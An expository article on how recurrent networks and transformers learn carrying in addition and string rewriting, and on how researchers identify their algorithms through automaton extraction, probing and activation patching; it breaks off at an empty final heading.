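# How neural networks learn to carry digits and rewrite strings, and how their algorithms are identified

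## What carrying and string rewriting require of a machine

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples, but nobody writes down the steps that the network follows. It can therefore add long numbers correctly without its builders knowing how. Interpretability researchers try to recover the steps from the activations, the numbers that a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Addition suits this work because engineers have long known several exact procedures for it and can state what each one has to store and when.

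Much of string rewriting suits it for the same reason. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a string transduction maps an input string to an output string. Reversing a word and turning "walk" into "walked" are both transductions. *Modular Descriptions of Regular Functions* (Gastin, 2019) gives the example of a program that strips the comments out of a file. Addition belongs to the same family, since it maps two strings of digits to a third.

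### An adder with two states

The simplest machine for such mappings is the finite-state transducer. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) defines a deterministic transducer by an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state and a transition function. The transition function takes the current state and the next input symbol, and returns the next state and a string to write, which may be empty. The machine reads its input once, from one end to the other, and can write a final string when it reaches an end marker. Its only memory is its current state, so a transducer with two states can store only one bit, however long the input.

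A machine can add two numbers with one bit of state if it reads them one column at a time from the least significant end, with each pair of aligned digits as a single symbol. The bit records the carry from each column to the next.

| Carry held | Column 0,0 | Column 0,1 or 1,0 | Column 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | write 0, hold 0 | write 1, hold 0 | write 0, hold 1 |
| 1 | write 1, hold 0 | write 0, hold 1 | write 1, hold 1 |

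To add 0111 and 0001 (7 + 1 in binary), the machine starts with carry 0 and reads the rightmost column, 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and moves to carry 1. The next two columns each hold 1 and 0, which make two with the carry, so both times the machine writes 0 and stays at carry 1. The last column holds 0 and 0, so the machine writes 1 and returns to carry 0. From right to left it has written 0, 0, 0, 1, which is 1000, or 8.

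If the first number had been 1111, the machine would have run out of input with a carry still stored. Plaxton's *Finite State Machines* (2005) leaves this problem for students to solve. Either an extra column of zeros or an end marker that makes the machine write out its stored carry will fix it. Iowa State University's *Serial Adder and Arbiter Circuit* presents the same two-state machine as hardware, with the advantage that one small circuit can add numbers of any length. Two states are enough in any number base. In decimal, for example, the largest column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1.

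### The same sum in other formats

This machine fails if it reads the columns from the most significant end, as does every other deterministic one-way finite-state machine. Suppose the first number is a 0 followed by a long run of 1s, and the second is either all zeros or all zeros with a final 1. The sums are 0111…1 and 1000…0, which differ in their first digit, but the two inputs are identical until the last column. The machine therefore can't write anything before it reads that column, and must then write the whole answer at once. Each of its finitely many transitions writes one fixed string, so there is a limit to how much it can write at the end, and a long enough sum exceeds that limit.

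Carrying is difficult more because of the notation than because of addition itself. Frougny's *On-line finite automata for addition in some numeration systems* describes an older scheme by Avizienis that allows negative digits. In base ten the digits run from −6 to 6, so many numbers can be written in several ways. For example, 4 is also "1, −6", or ten minus six. This flexibility lets each column absorb any carry from its right, so no carry travels further than one column. A finite machine can then add from the most significant digit, with a delay of one digit.

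With ordinary digits, a machine can handle carries in two other ways, each of which gives a larger class of transductions. It can guess at each column whether a carry will arrive from the right, write the digit accordingly, and abandon the run if a later column contradicts the guess, so that exactly one run survives. Or it can move its reading head back and forth over the input. Gastin and Strobl et al. both describe the resulting hierarchy, in which each class contains the ones above it.

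| Class | Machine | A function in the class | A function outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one-way, deterministic | column addition, low digit first | column addition, high digit first |
| Rational | one-way, may guess, one output per input | column addition, high digit first | reversing a string |
| Regular | two-way, deterministic | reversing a string, or writing it twice | writing a string as many times as it has symbols |
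| Polyregular | two-way, with a stack of markers it can leave on the input | writing a string as many times as it has symbols | any output that grows exponentially with the input |

People usually type a sum with one operand after the other, as in 352+647, rather than in columns. In that layout, no machine in the first three rows can add numbers of arbitrary length. The proof uses regular sets of strings, which are the sets that a finite automaton (a finite-state machine that only accepts or rejects) can recognise. For any regular set of outputs, the inputs that a two-way transducer maps into that set also form a regular set. *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* (Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known properties of two-way transducers.

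The outputs that consist entirely of nines form a regular set, since an automaton need only check each digit. If a two-way transducer could add, the inputs that produce those outputs would also form a regular set, but they don't. After "352+", the only three-digit number that gives a sum of all nines is 647; after "353+", it is 646. An automaton that has read the first operand must therefore be in a different state for each possible value of it. There are infinitely many possible values and the automaton has a fixed number of states, so no such transducer can exist.

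Bojańczyk and colleagues illustrate the difference by cutting the input in two, giving the parts to two people called Alice and Bob, and asking how much the two must tell each other to work out the answer. When the columns are read from the low end, Alice needs to pass on only one bit besides the digits she has already worked out. When the operands are written one after the other and the cut falls at the plus sign, Bob needs Alice's whole number. This fits the ranking of tasks by memory in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, where Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) put binary addition among the tasks that need a tape. They also hold that reversing a string takes a stack, although the table above shows that a two-way machine can do it with no memory beyond its states. Both are right, because their transducer reads the input once and writes only afterwards, whereas a two-way machine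 can go back and reread the input.

### Generating, blocking and passing columns

The two-state adder works through the columns in order, but carrying doesn't require this. The digits in a column determine which of three types it is before any carry is known. A generating column always produces a carry (1,1 in binary; a digit sum of 10 or more in decimal). A blocking column never does (0,0 in binary; a digit sum of 8 or less in decimal). A passing column produces a carry only if it receives one (a single 1 in binary; a digit sum of exactly 9 in decimal). A carry chain is an unbroken run of columns through which one carry travels.

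A column is of sort G if it always sends out a carry, B if it never does, and P if it sends out a carry exactly when it receives one. A block of adjacent columns also behaves in one of these three ways, so it has a sort too. If the more significant of two adjacent blocks is G or B, the combined block has that sort. If it is P, the combined block has the sort of the less significant block.

In 0111 + 0001, the columns from left to right are B, P, P, G. The three on the right combine to G, so a carry reaches the leftmost column and the sum's digit there is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. All four columns combine to B, so the sum does not overflow.

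The rule is associative: for three neighbouring blocks it makes no difference which pair one combines first. Either way the result is the sort of the most significant block that is not P, or P if all three are. Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, prove it in symbols. They describe a block by two bits, g for "generates" and p for "passes", and write the combination as

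(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or (p and g′), p and p′).

For three blocks, numbered 3, 2, 1 from the most significant down, both ways of grouping them give the same pair of bits. The first bit is "g₃, or p₃ and g₂, or p₃ and p₂ and g₁", and the second is "p₃ and p₂ and p₁". The order of the blocks still matters, since G above B gives G and B above G gives B.

Associativity lets a machine combine columns in parallel instead of going column by column. Eight columns make four pairs, the four pairs make two blocks of four, and these make one block of eight, so the sort of the whole row is known after three rounds. The full version, called a scan, returns the combined result for every stretch that begins at the start of the sequence, and hence every carry. MIT's *Parallel Prefix* (2004) counts n − 1 operations for a serial scan of n elements, against about 2 log₂ n parallel rounds if each element has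 its own processor. Brent and Kung compare whole adders, counting one time unit per logical operation, and find that the parallel method takes 12 units against 15 for the serial method on 8-bit numbers, and 24 against 127 on 64-bit numbers.

The two procedures give identical answers but store different intermediate results. The serial adder has one definite carry at each step. The scan stores the sort of each block, and many blocks are P, meaning their carry is undetermined until the carry from the lower digits is known.

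### Recurrent networks and transformers

Most of the cases that follow use one of two network designs. The first, the recurrent network, reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector of activations that it recomputes from the previous hidden state and the new symbol. It resembles a transducer, except that its hidden state consists of real numbers and need not settle into a finite set of values. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) trains such networks in several number bases, using the convenient format of one column per step, lowest digit first.

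A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes its whole input at once. The input is split into tokens, which may be single digits or longer pieces of text, and each token's position has its own vector. Each layer in a stack adds something to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads first move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the other positions and brings in a weighted average of the information they hold. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer that moved a carry one column per layer would run out of layers on a long chain of carries.

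A transformer that writes its answer one digit at a time can avoid this problem if it writes the low digits first. Comparing the digit it has just written with the two operand digits in that column shows whether a carry came in, and therefore whether one goes out. The transformer can then recover the carry from the written answer instead of storing it as an adder does. This doesn't work when the most significant digit comes first.

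Networks do not always learn addition from the lowest digit up. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained on sums of four three-digit numbers mastered the most significant digit first and the least significant last. They did so regardless of the order of the output digits, and also when the digits of each operand were reversed. This learning order does not show what the finished network computes, but it is a reason not to assume that the network uses the schoolbook method.

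### Why correct answers do not reveal the algorithm

A third procedure takes less computation than the serial adder or the scan. It is incorrect in general but rarely gives a wrong answer. It finds the carry into a column by inspecting only the next few lower columns, and guesses if they all pass a carry along. Kim and No (2026) calculate in *The Confidence Shortcut* how rarely it has to guess. With random decimal digits, one column in ten passes a carry along, so the chance that w columns in a row all do is 10⁻ʷ. A rule that inspects four columns therefore misses the source of the carry once in ten thousand digits.

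Kim and No trained small two-layer transformers on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. These were masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, normally choosing the one they are most confident about at each step. One training method put extra weight on digits that were already easy for the model. The resulting model got 99.9% of 10,000 ordinary sums right, but only 2.6% of sums with at least 28 passing columns in a row. Testing on random sums alone would miss this failure.

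More training data of the same kind might not have helped. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained networks on randomly generated transducers. The networks mostly learned a transducer completely or failed outright, and success required about 400 examples of each transition. The decimal adder has 200 transitions (two carry values times 100 digit pairs), so 20,000 sums of 32 columns use each one about 3,200 times on average. The networks and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how a network can be trained on every transition of the right machine thousands of times and still learn something else.

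A model's errors reveal more about its algorithm than its correct answers do. Kim and No trained a second model by a different method, and it sometimes filled in the digit just above a long chain before any digit of the chain itself. In all 751 such cases, it behaved as if the carry into that column equalled the carry out of it. When the column held 5 and 1, which blocks a carry, the model wrote 6, as if there were no incoming carry, even when the true digit was 7. This rule gave the right digit 441 times and the wrong one 310 times. The same type of error also occurs outside toy models. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, made such errors on 8.5% of 200 sums with chains of length 28, but solved them all when made to fill in its answer from the lowest digit up.

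A network that makes no errors provides less evidence about which algorithm it uses. The serial adder and the scan give the same answer on every input, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. A researcher has to look inside the network instead for a signature, the pattern of internal results that a candidate algorithm would produce.

### Looking inside

The least invasive way to examine a network's hidden states is to plot them. A hidden state may have hundreds of coordinates, so principal component analysis is used to find the few directions along which the states vary most. When the states of a recurrent adder are plotted along the first two or three of these directions, they may form two clusters, one for each carry value. The plot can mislead, because a network may store crucial information along a direction in which its states hardly vary.

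A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the carry, from a network's hidden states. If it succeeds on inputs it has not seen, the hidden states contain enough information to predict that quantity. This does not show that the network computes the carry, because a probe can work out most carries from a hidden state that contains only the digits of the last few columns.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to learn which components it uses. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average, and record which behaviour breaks. If only the sums with carries go wrong, that head is probably involved in carrying. The errors may also be an indirect effect of the ablation, because later layers now receive activations unlike any in training.

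Activation patching replaces a hidden state with the one that the same network produced on another input. Suppose a recurrent network adds 0111 + 0000 from the low end, and after the first column a researcher swaps in its hidden state from the same point in 0111 + 0001. The network has already output the first digit, 1. If the hidden state stores the carry and the network relies on it, the remaining digits will be 0, 0 and 1, making the answer 1001, or 9. The original sums are 7 and 8, and a network that ignored the stored carry would not be expected to produce 9.

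## Recurrent networks that add bits and store the carry

Like the two-state adder, a recurrent network that reads one digit column per step passes only its current state on to the next column. In the simplest recurrent design, the Elman network, the hidden state after column t is

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b).

Here xₜ encodes the two digits of the column, W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Information from earlier columns reaches the current one only through U, and the network needs just one bit of it, the carry, to add correctly.

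An Elman network still needs more than two states because it calculates its output from the hidden state hₜ alone, so hₜ must contain both the digit to write and the carry to pass on. This corresponds to a Moore machine in automata theory, in which each state has one fixed output. The two-state adder is a Mealy machine, in which the output depends on both the state and the input symbol. A Moore machine that adds needs a state for every possible column total, including the carry, which makes four states in binary, eight in base 4 and twenty in decimal.

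Researchers were training recurrent networks to add multi-digit numbers in the late 1980s. *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures* compared the Elman network with Jordan's older design and found that one could carry out procedures that the other could not. Soon afterwards, other researchers began to extract finite-state machines from trained networks by clustering their hidden states. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reviews this work and extends it to machines that rewrite strings.

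### One neuron that feeds back

The hidden states of a trained network usually spread over a continuous range, which makes it hard to separate one state from another. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, reduced this difficulty by adding random noise to the input of each recurrent neuron. Noise changes a neuron's output a lot when its input is near zero, where the tanh curve is steep, but hardly at all when the input is large and the curve is flat, so training pushed the neurons towards outputs of +1 or −1. The researchers also penalised large weights, which silenced neurons that contributed little, and scaled the noise by each neuron's previous activation so that silent neurons received none.

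Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks of 20 recurrent neurons to add numbers in bases 2 and 4, until the networks made no errors on the training or validation data. In the base 4 network only six neurons stayed active, and only one of these, neuron 14, had substantial connections back into the recurrent layer. The researchers describe it as "presumably coding the carry". The wiring is good evidence for this, even without an intervention on the neuron, because a correct adder must pass the carry from column to column, and neuron 14 was the network's only substantial route for doing so.

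The six active neurons could have produced 64 combinations of +1 and −1, but the hidden states fell into only 14 tight clusters. From any point in a cluster, a given input symbol always led to the same next cluster. The clusters therefore behave like the states of an automaton, and a researcher can write down its transition table by recording which cluster each symbol leads to from each cluster.

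An automaton extracted in this way often has more states than it needs. A minimisation algorithm merges any two states that would give the same outputs for any further input. In an example from Oliva and Lago-Fernández, a network that recognises a set of strings of a's and b's has eight clusters, which reduce to five states, the fewest possible for that set. They report that extraction gave the minimal machine for every problem they tried. For addition in base 4, the minimal machine has eight states, so six of the 14 clusters are surplus. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) describes a program that automates a further step by finding integers or bits in a network's hidden states and turning the resulting lookup tables into Python code.

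Extraction can also yield a finite-state machine that the network doesn't implement. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) describes how sensitivity to initial conditions can cause this error. Two hidden states may be close enough to share a cluster but still drift apart many symbols later. The automaton would then be wrong about long inputs even if it matched the network on every short one.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández checked for such drift in two ways. The first test used only string recognition tasks. Networks trained on strings of at most 100 symbols made no errors on strings of a million symbols, whereas a standard LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, began to fail at around 300,000 symbols on one task and much earlier on another. The second test included the base 4 adder. The researchers started the network in each cluster, added random disturbances to its hidden state,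 and fed it every possible string of five symbols. Within a few steps the hidden states had returned almost exactly to the centres of the expected clusters, so the network shrinks the small differences from which drift would have to grow.

### Moving the digit out of memory

The other neurons in these networks are harder to interpret. In *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, the same two researchers trained an Elman network to add in binary, and three neurons stayed active. One held the carry, another held the carry from the step before, and the third behaved like an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. In decimal, ten neurons stayed active. One held the carry, and the others helped compute the output digit in patterns that the researchers could not interpret.

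In their dual network, a separate layer does this work. It receives the recurrent layer's output and the current input but has no recurrent connections of its own. The recurrent layer therefore has to keep only what later columns need. After training in decimal, only two of the recurrent layer's neurons remained active, and the researchers found the same solution in every base they tried.

The carry is one bit, but a network may need more than one neuron to store it, because the second layer reads the hidden state after the current column has updated it. By then, a neuron that holds only the outgoing carry may no longer show whether a carry came in. For example, a column of 7 and 8 always sends out a carry, but its digit is 5 without an incoming carry and 6 with one. A second neuron can keep the incoming carry for one more step. The automaton extracted from the dual network is a Mealy machine,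 and its transition diagram is the same in every base apart from the labels.

### An adder small enough to prove correct

These networks passed every test, but no finite test covers all sums. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found an adder simple enough to prove correct. They selected networks by minimum description length, a principle that favours the model with the smallest total of the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to write down the data given the model's predictions. This penalises both large networks that memorise their examples and tiny networks that predict poorly.

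To measure the first length, Lan and colleagues encoded each network in bits. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so that 1/2 takes fewer bits than 17/39, and used more bits for more complicated units: none for a linear unit, four for one that rounds down, and eight for one that jumps from 0 to 1. Gradient descent cannot add or remove units, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It ran 250 populations of 500 networks for 25,000 generations. At each step it picked two networks at random, deleted the one with the worse score and added a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a unit or connection, or change a weight or a unit's type.

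For addition, the networks received one pair of bits per step, lowest first, and had to give the probability that the next digit of the sum was 1. One training set held all 100 pairs of numbers up to 10, and the other held all 400 pairs up to 20. Besides its two inputs, the network found with the larger set has only three units:

- Unit 4 adds the two input bits and the value that unit 3 had at the previous step.
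- Unit 3 halves the value of unit 4 and rounds down.
- Unit 2, the output, subtracts twice the value of unit 3 from the value of unit 4.

To add 0111 and 0011 (7 + 3), the network goes through these steps:

| Column, from the right | Input bits | Unit 4 (total) | Unit 3 (carry out) | Unit 2 (digit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
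| 4 | 0, 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The digits, from right to left, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which makes 1010, or 10.

Induction on the columns proves that this works for numbers of any length. At the first column, unit 3 has no previous value, so the network uses 0, which is the correct incoming carry. Suppose unit 3 holds the correct carry after some column. At the next column, unit 4 holds the sum of the two bits and that carry, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Halving this sum and rounding down gives 0, 0, 1 or 1, the correct outgoing carry in each case. Subtracting twice the new carry from the sum leaves 0, 1, 0 or 1, the correct digit. Unit 3 therefore holds the correct carry again, and the same argument applies to every later column.

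Lan and colleagues also tested the network on 62,500 pairs it had not seen, and it added all of them correctly. None of those numbers had more than nine bits, so the tests alone could not rule out a failure at the tenth bit. The proof rules this out because it covers every possible column total. It also holds on real computers, since the units take only small whole numbers and halves as values, which a computer stores exactly. Lan and colleagues point out that the same design adds three or more numbers if unit 4 receives more inputs. The carry can then exceed 1, but halving and rounding down still gives the right value.

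For comparison, Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks on the same pairs, and the best reached only 79.4% on the test. Ordinary training can still produce an adder, since Oliva and Lago-Fernández obtained error-free ones from training strings of 200,000 symbols. Together, these results suggest that standard networks need far more examples.

The training objective may be part of the reason. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found that, for one simple language, the correct network is an optimum under minimum description length but not under the usual objectives, even with penalties on large weights. However, on strings with two kinds of matched brackets, which require a stack, the genetic search missed a hand-built network of 23 units that scored better than the one it found.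 *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes this failure to the search.

### How hidden states merge during training

Ordinary gradient descent can also produce a finite-state machine, without noise or any reward for simplicity. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed this in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* on the streaming parity task, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs 0 if it has seen an even number of 1s so far and 1 if it has seen an odd number. Like binary addition, this takes one bit of memory. Parity is harder in one respect, because every 1 in the string affects the answer, whereas in addition a generating or blocking column makes all earlier carries irrelevant.

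They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every string of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton by recording the hidden state that each string produced and treating states that lay very close together as one. At first, when the weights were still small and random, the automaton had few states. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string, so the network had in effect memorised the training set. As the training error approached zero, the states merged until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the error on longer strings dropped suddenly, at all lengths at once. In one test the network remained accurate on strings of 10,000 symbols.

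Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings have nearby hidden states and should lead to the same output, but the network gets only one of them right. Nearby hidden states produce similar outputs, so moving the hidden state of the string it gets wrong towards the other reduces the error. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two states together. If the strings should lead to different outputs at some later point, the states stop approaching each other before they merge.

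Van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a mathematical model of two nearby hidden states. It predicts that they merge only if the correct outputs are the same after every continuation in the training data, and if

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks the distance between hidden states, and it is below 1 if the initial weights are small. C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. When G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so long strings should merge more easily than short ones. More training data and smaller initial weights should also make merging easier.

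The experiments largely agreed. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged had the same correct outputs after every continuation. Strings below a certain length did not merge, and some pairs that could have merged never did, perhaps because they never came close enough. The final automaton therefore had many more states than necessary, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

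The sudden improvement on long strings follows from the merging. Suppose that, after part of a long string, the network is in the same state as after some short training string with the same parity. The next symbol then has the same effect in both cases, and the network moves to a state that it also reaches after another training string, again with the correct parity. This argument resembles the proof for the adder of Lan and colleagues, but it is weaker because the merged hidden states are close together, not identical. Kolen's objection therefore still applies, and the test on 10,000 symbols is needed as evidence.

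Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network learned its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100% across a sharp boundary. The networks that reached 100% had merged the tree into a finite machine, while those at chance had kept the tree. This may be one reason why the standard networks of Lan and colleagues failed when trained on only 400 sums. Van Rossem and Saxe did not train on addition, but they found similar merging on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. In a transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, the attention patterns merged but the hidden states did not.

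### Swapping one carry for another

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reviews studies that found it much harder to extract an accurate automaton from gated networks such as LSTMs. A researcher who already has a candidate algorithm can instead test it by activation patching. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) did this with a GRU, another gated network, that had 16 hidden units. It added two 4-bit numbers from the lowest column up and was correct on all 256 possible input pairs. Their candidate algorithm was the serial adder, with three internal carries, C₁, C₂ and C₃, out of the first three columns.

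The test uses pairs of sums, a base and a source, as in the earlier example where 7 + 0 took its first carry from 7 + 1 and came out as 9. Part of the GRU's hidden state corresponds to C₁ if replacing it with the same part from the source changes the answer just as swapping C₁ does in the serial adder. The score is the share of pairs on which the patched network and the patched adder give the same answer. Chang and colleagues gave equal weight to pairs in which the source changes the carry and pairs in which it doesn't, so a swap that did nothing would score 50%.

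The difficulty is finding the right part of the hidden state. PLOT first records how swapping each carry changes the adder's five output bits over many pairs, which gives each carry a signature. It does the same for each candidate part of the GRU. It then uses optimal transport to match carries to parts so that the total difference between their signatures is as small as possible. It uses a separate set of pairs to choose how many parts to swap and how strongly, and a third set to measure the score.

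The candidate parts could be blocks of neurons or principal components. PLOT could search all four time steps at once, or choose a time step first and then search within it. The main alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn which directions to swap. DAS can search every time step or only those PLOT selected. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Score | Running time (seconds) |
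|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage, neurons | 76.7% | 24.6 |
| PLOT, one stage, principal components | 90.0% | 24.7 |
| PLOT, two stages, neurons | 79.2% | 20.1 |
| PLOT, two stages, principal components | 93.6% | 20.4 |
| DAS at the time steps PLOT chose | 99.1% | 15.2 |
| DAS at every time step | 99.1% | 54.7 |

In the run that Chang and colleagues illustrate, two-stage PLOT placed C₁, C₂ and C₃ in the hidden states after the first, second and third columns. These time steps are expected, because a network that reads the columns in order has nowhere else to keep a carry. The more informative result is that PLOT needed to swap only one, two and one of the 16 directions with principal components, whereas it swapped 8, 16 and 8 with neurons.

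The GRU, like an Elman network, reads each digit from the same hidden state that holds the carry, which probably explains the poor scores for neurons. Swapping the whole state after the first column would replace the first digit as well as the carry, so the patched sum of 7 + 0 would be 8 instead of 9. Swapping a few well-chosen directions can change the carry without changing the digit.

At a score of 99.1%, the network and the adder still disagree on some pairs, and Chang and colleagues caution that a high score alone does not establish an exact match. Their GRU also only added numbers of up to four bits, so the swaps can't show whether its carry would stay stable over a long sum.

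## Turning a trained recurrent network into a string-rewriting machine

An adder that reads one column at a time writes one digit per column, so each output digit clearly belongs to one input. The match is less clear in most string rewriting. "Run" has three letters and "runs" has four, and a list of such pairs does not show which input letter should produce the extra "s". In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Michael Ginn, Alexis Palmer and Mans Hulden first match output letters to input letters, then train a recurrent network and convert it into a finite-state transducer. Transducers are useful because they run fast enough for phone keyboards, but an expert needs about forty hours to write one that handles the basic inflection of a single language.

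### Pairing input and output letters

The input for "runs" is the dictionary form with grammatical tags in front: third person, singular, present, r, u, n. An alignment program pairs input and output symbols from left to right and may pair a symbol with ε, the empty string. The simplest alignment pairs each tag with ε. The remaining pairs, written input:output, are r:r, u:u, n:n and ε:s.

Many other alignments are possible, so the program favours pairs that are common across the whole training set. It starts with some alignment of every word and counts the pairs. Then it takes one word at a time, subtracts that word's pairs from the counts, draws a new alignment with probabilities based on the remaining counts, and adds the new pairs back. After many rounds it picks the most probable alignment of each word. When Ginn and colleagues used a simpler program that minimises the number of edits,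 it hardly reduced accuracy on inflection. Accuracy on Georgian pronunciation fell from 0.596 to 0.407, because letters and phonetic symbols come from different alphabets and the simpler program scores every pairing as equally bad.

The pair ε:s would become a transition that reads nothing. The machine could take it or wait for the next letter, so one input could lead to two outputs. The researchers therefore merge the "s" into a neighbouring pair, which leaves r:r, u:u and n:ns. For inflection, they merge the most frequent combination in the data first and repeat until no empty inputs remain. Each pair is now a possible transition, but the states that the transitions connect still have to be determined.

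### Training a network that resembles a transducer

The states come from an Elman network with a single layer of 16 to 128 hidden units. At each step it predicts the next output from its hidden state and the next input symbol:

p(yₜ₊₁) = softmax(W [hₜ, xₜ₊₁]).

Here [hₜ, xₜ₊₁] is the hidden state joined to the encoded input symbol, W is a weight matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The network therefore has the form of a Mealy machine, like the dual network that learned addition.

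Earlier researchers mostly trained networks to accept or reject whole strings. Ginn and colleagues expected their objective to separate the hidden states better, but their comparison did not confirm this. Accept-or-reject training gave a slightly better transducer on Kongo inflection (0.859 against 0.846) and a worse one on Georgian pronunciation (0.560 against 0.596).

They also penalise the spectral norm of the network's weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the recurrent matrix has a norm of 0.9, two hidden states that read the same symbol end up at most 0.9 times as far apart, because tanh never increases a distance. This counters the drift that Kolen warned about, and Ginn and colleagues report that it made extraction more robust. But a penalty strong enough to push the norm below 1 would also make states converge that ought to stay distinct.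 An adder's two carry states, for example, would move closer together along a carry chain until the carry was lost. The penalty only discourages large norms, and its weight in the loss is a tenth of the prediction error's.

Their reason for avoiding gated networks is weaker. They argue that an Elman network's next state depends only on its current state and the input, whereas the memory cells of LSTMs and GRUs retain information about earlier states. But a GRU has no separate memory cell, and an LSTM's next state also depends only on its current state and the input if the cell is counted as part of the state.

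Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained five network designs on the Tomita languages, seven standard sets of strings over two symbols. They clustered the hidden states and tried to extract the correct automaton for each language from the clusters. For the two hardest languages, they never succeeded with an LSTM, a GRU or an Elman network. The most reliable design was the second-order network, in which each input symbol has its own matrix for updating the state.

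### Clusters, conflicts and splits

After training, Ginn and colleagues record the hidden states that the network produces on the training words. These are too few to supply all the transitions the transducer needs, and it produces no output if its current state has no transition for the next symbol. They therefore add synthetic inputs. For inflection they combine known words with other tags, and for the other tasks they generate strings of up to six symbols from letter sequences in the training data. Leaving out the synthetic inputs lowered accuracy by up to eight points on inflection and pronunciation.

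They then cluster the hidden states with k-means and read the transitions off the recorded strings, much as researchers did with the adders. For example, if the hidden state is in cluster 5 after the tags and "ru", and in cluster 9 after "run", the machine gets a transition from 5 to 9 that reads "n" and writes "ns".

Transitions from the same cluster can conflict. Suppose the data also includes the past tense of "run", with the pairs r:r, u:a and n:n. If one cluster holds the states after "r" for both tenses, reading "u" from it should write "u" for one tense and "a" for the other. When both transitions occur more often than a set threshold, the algorithm trains a small classifier to separate the two groups of hidden states and gives each group its own cluster.

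This moves the conflict one step back. Reading "r" after the tags now leads to two different clusters, so the algorithm must recheck the earlier cluster and may split that too. The splitting stops at the tags, where the inputs differ. The algorithm deletes conflicting transitions that fall below the threshold, which are probably noise. Finally, it removes unreachable states and minimises the machine, treating each input–output pair as a single symbol.

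### Results against other methods

The main baseline is OSTIA, a classical algorithm that uses no network. It builds a tree with one branch for every training input, moves each output as close to the start as possible, and merges states wherever the merge contradicts no training example. The data-driven variant considers merges in a different order and needs fewer examples. For inflection, Ginn and colleagues also compare their machines with transducers that linguistics students wrote by hand. The scores below are the share of unseen inputs for which the whole output was right.

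| Task and language | By hand | OSTIA | Data-driven OSTIA | From the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Akan | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.615 | 0.975 |
| Inflection, Cebuano | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.865 |
| Inflection, Ingrian | 0.929 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.438 |
| Inflection, Swahili | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.526 |
| Pronunciation, Romanian | – | 0.298 | 0.271 | 0.598 |
| Pronunciation, Korean | – | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.057 |
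| Historical spelling, Slovenian | – | 0.644 | 0.628 | 0.801 |
| Historical spelling, Icelandic | – | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.507 |

The machine built from the network beat both versions of OSTIA on 21 of the 22 inflection datasets, all but Swahili, and came within five points of the handmade transducer on nine. It also won on all 15 pronunciation datasets, although its best score there was only 0.598. On historical spelling, where the task is to turn forms such as "thaire" into "their", it won on four of seven datasets. Some of those wins are modest, since copying the Slovenian input already scores 0.754.

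OSTIA merges two states unless the merge contradicts a training example, so with few examples it merges many unrelated states. The network's hidden states provide another way to test whether two states should be merged. The comparison is not quite fair on the largest datasets, where OSTIA could take nearly 100 days and the researchers stopped it after one day. This limit affected the data-driven variant on six of the seven spelling datasets.

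### Outputs that depend on later letters

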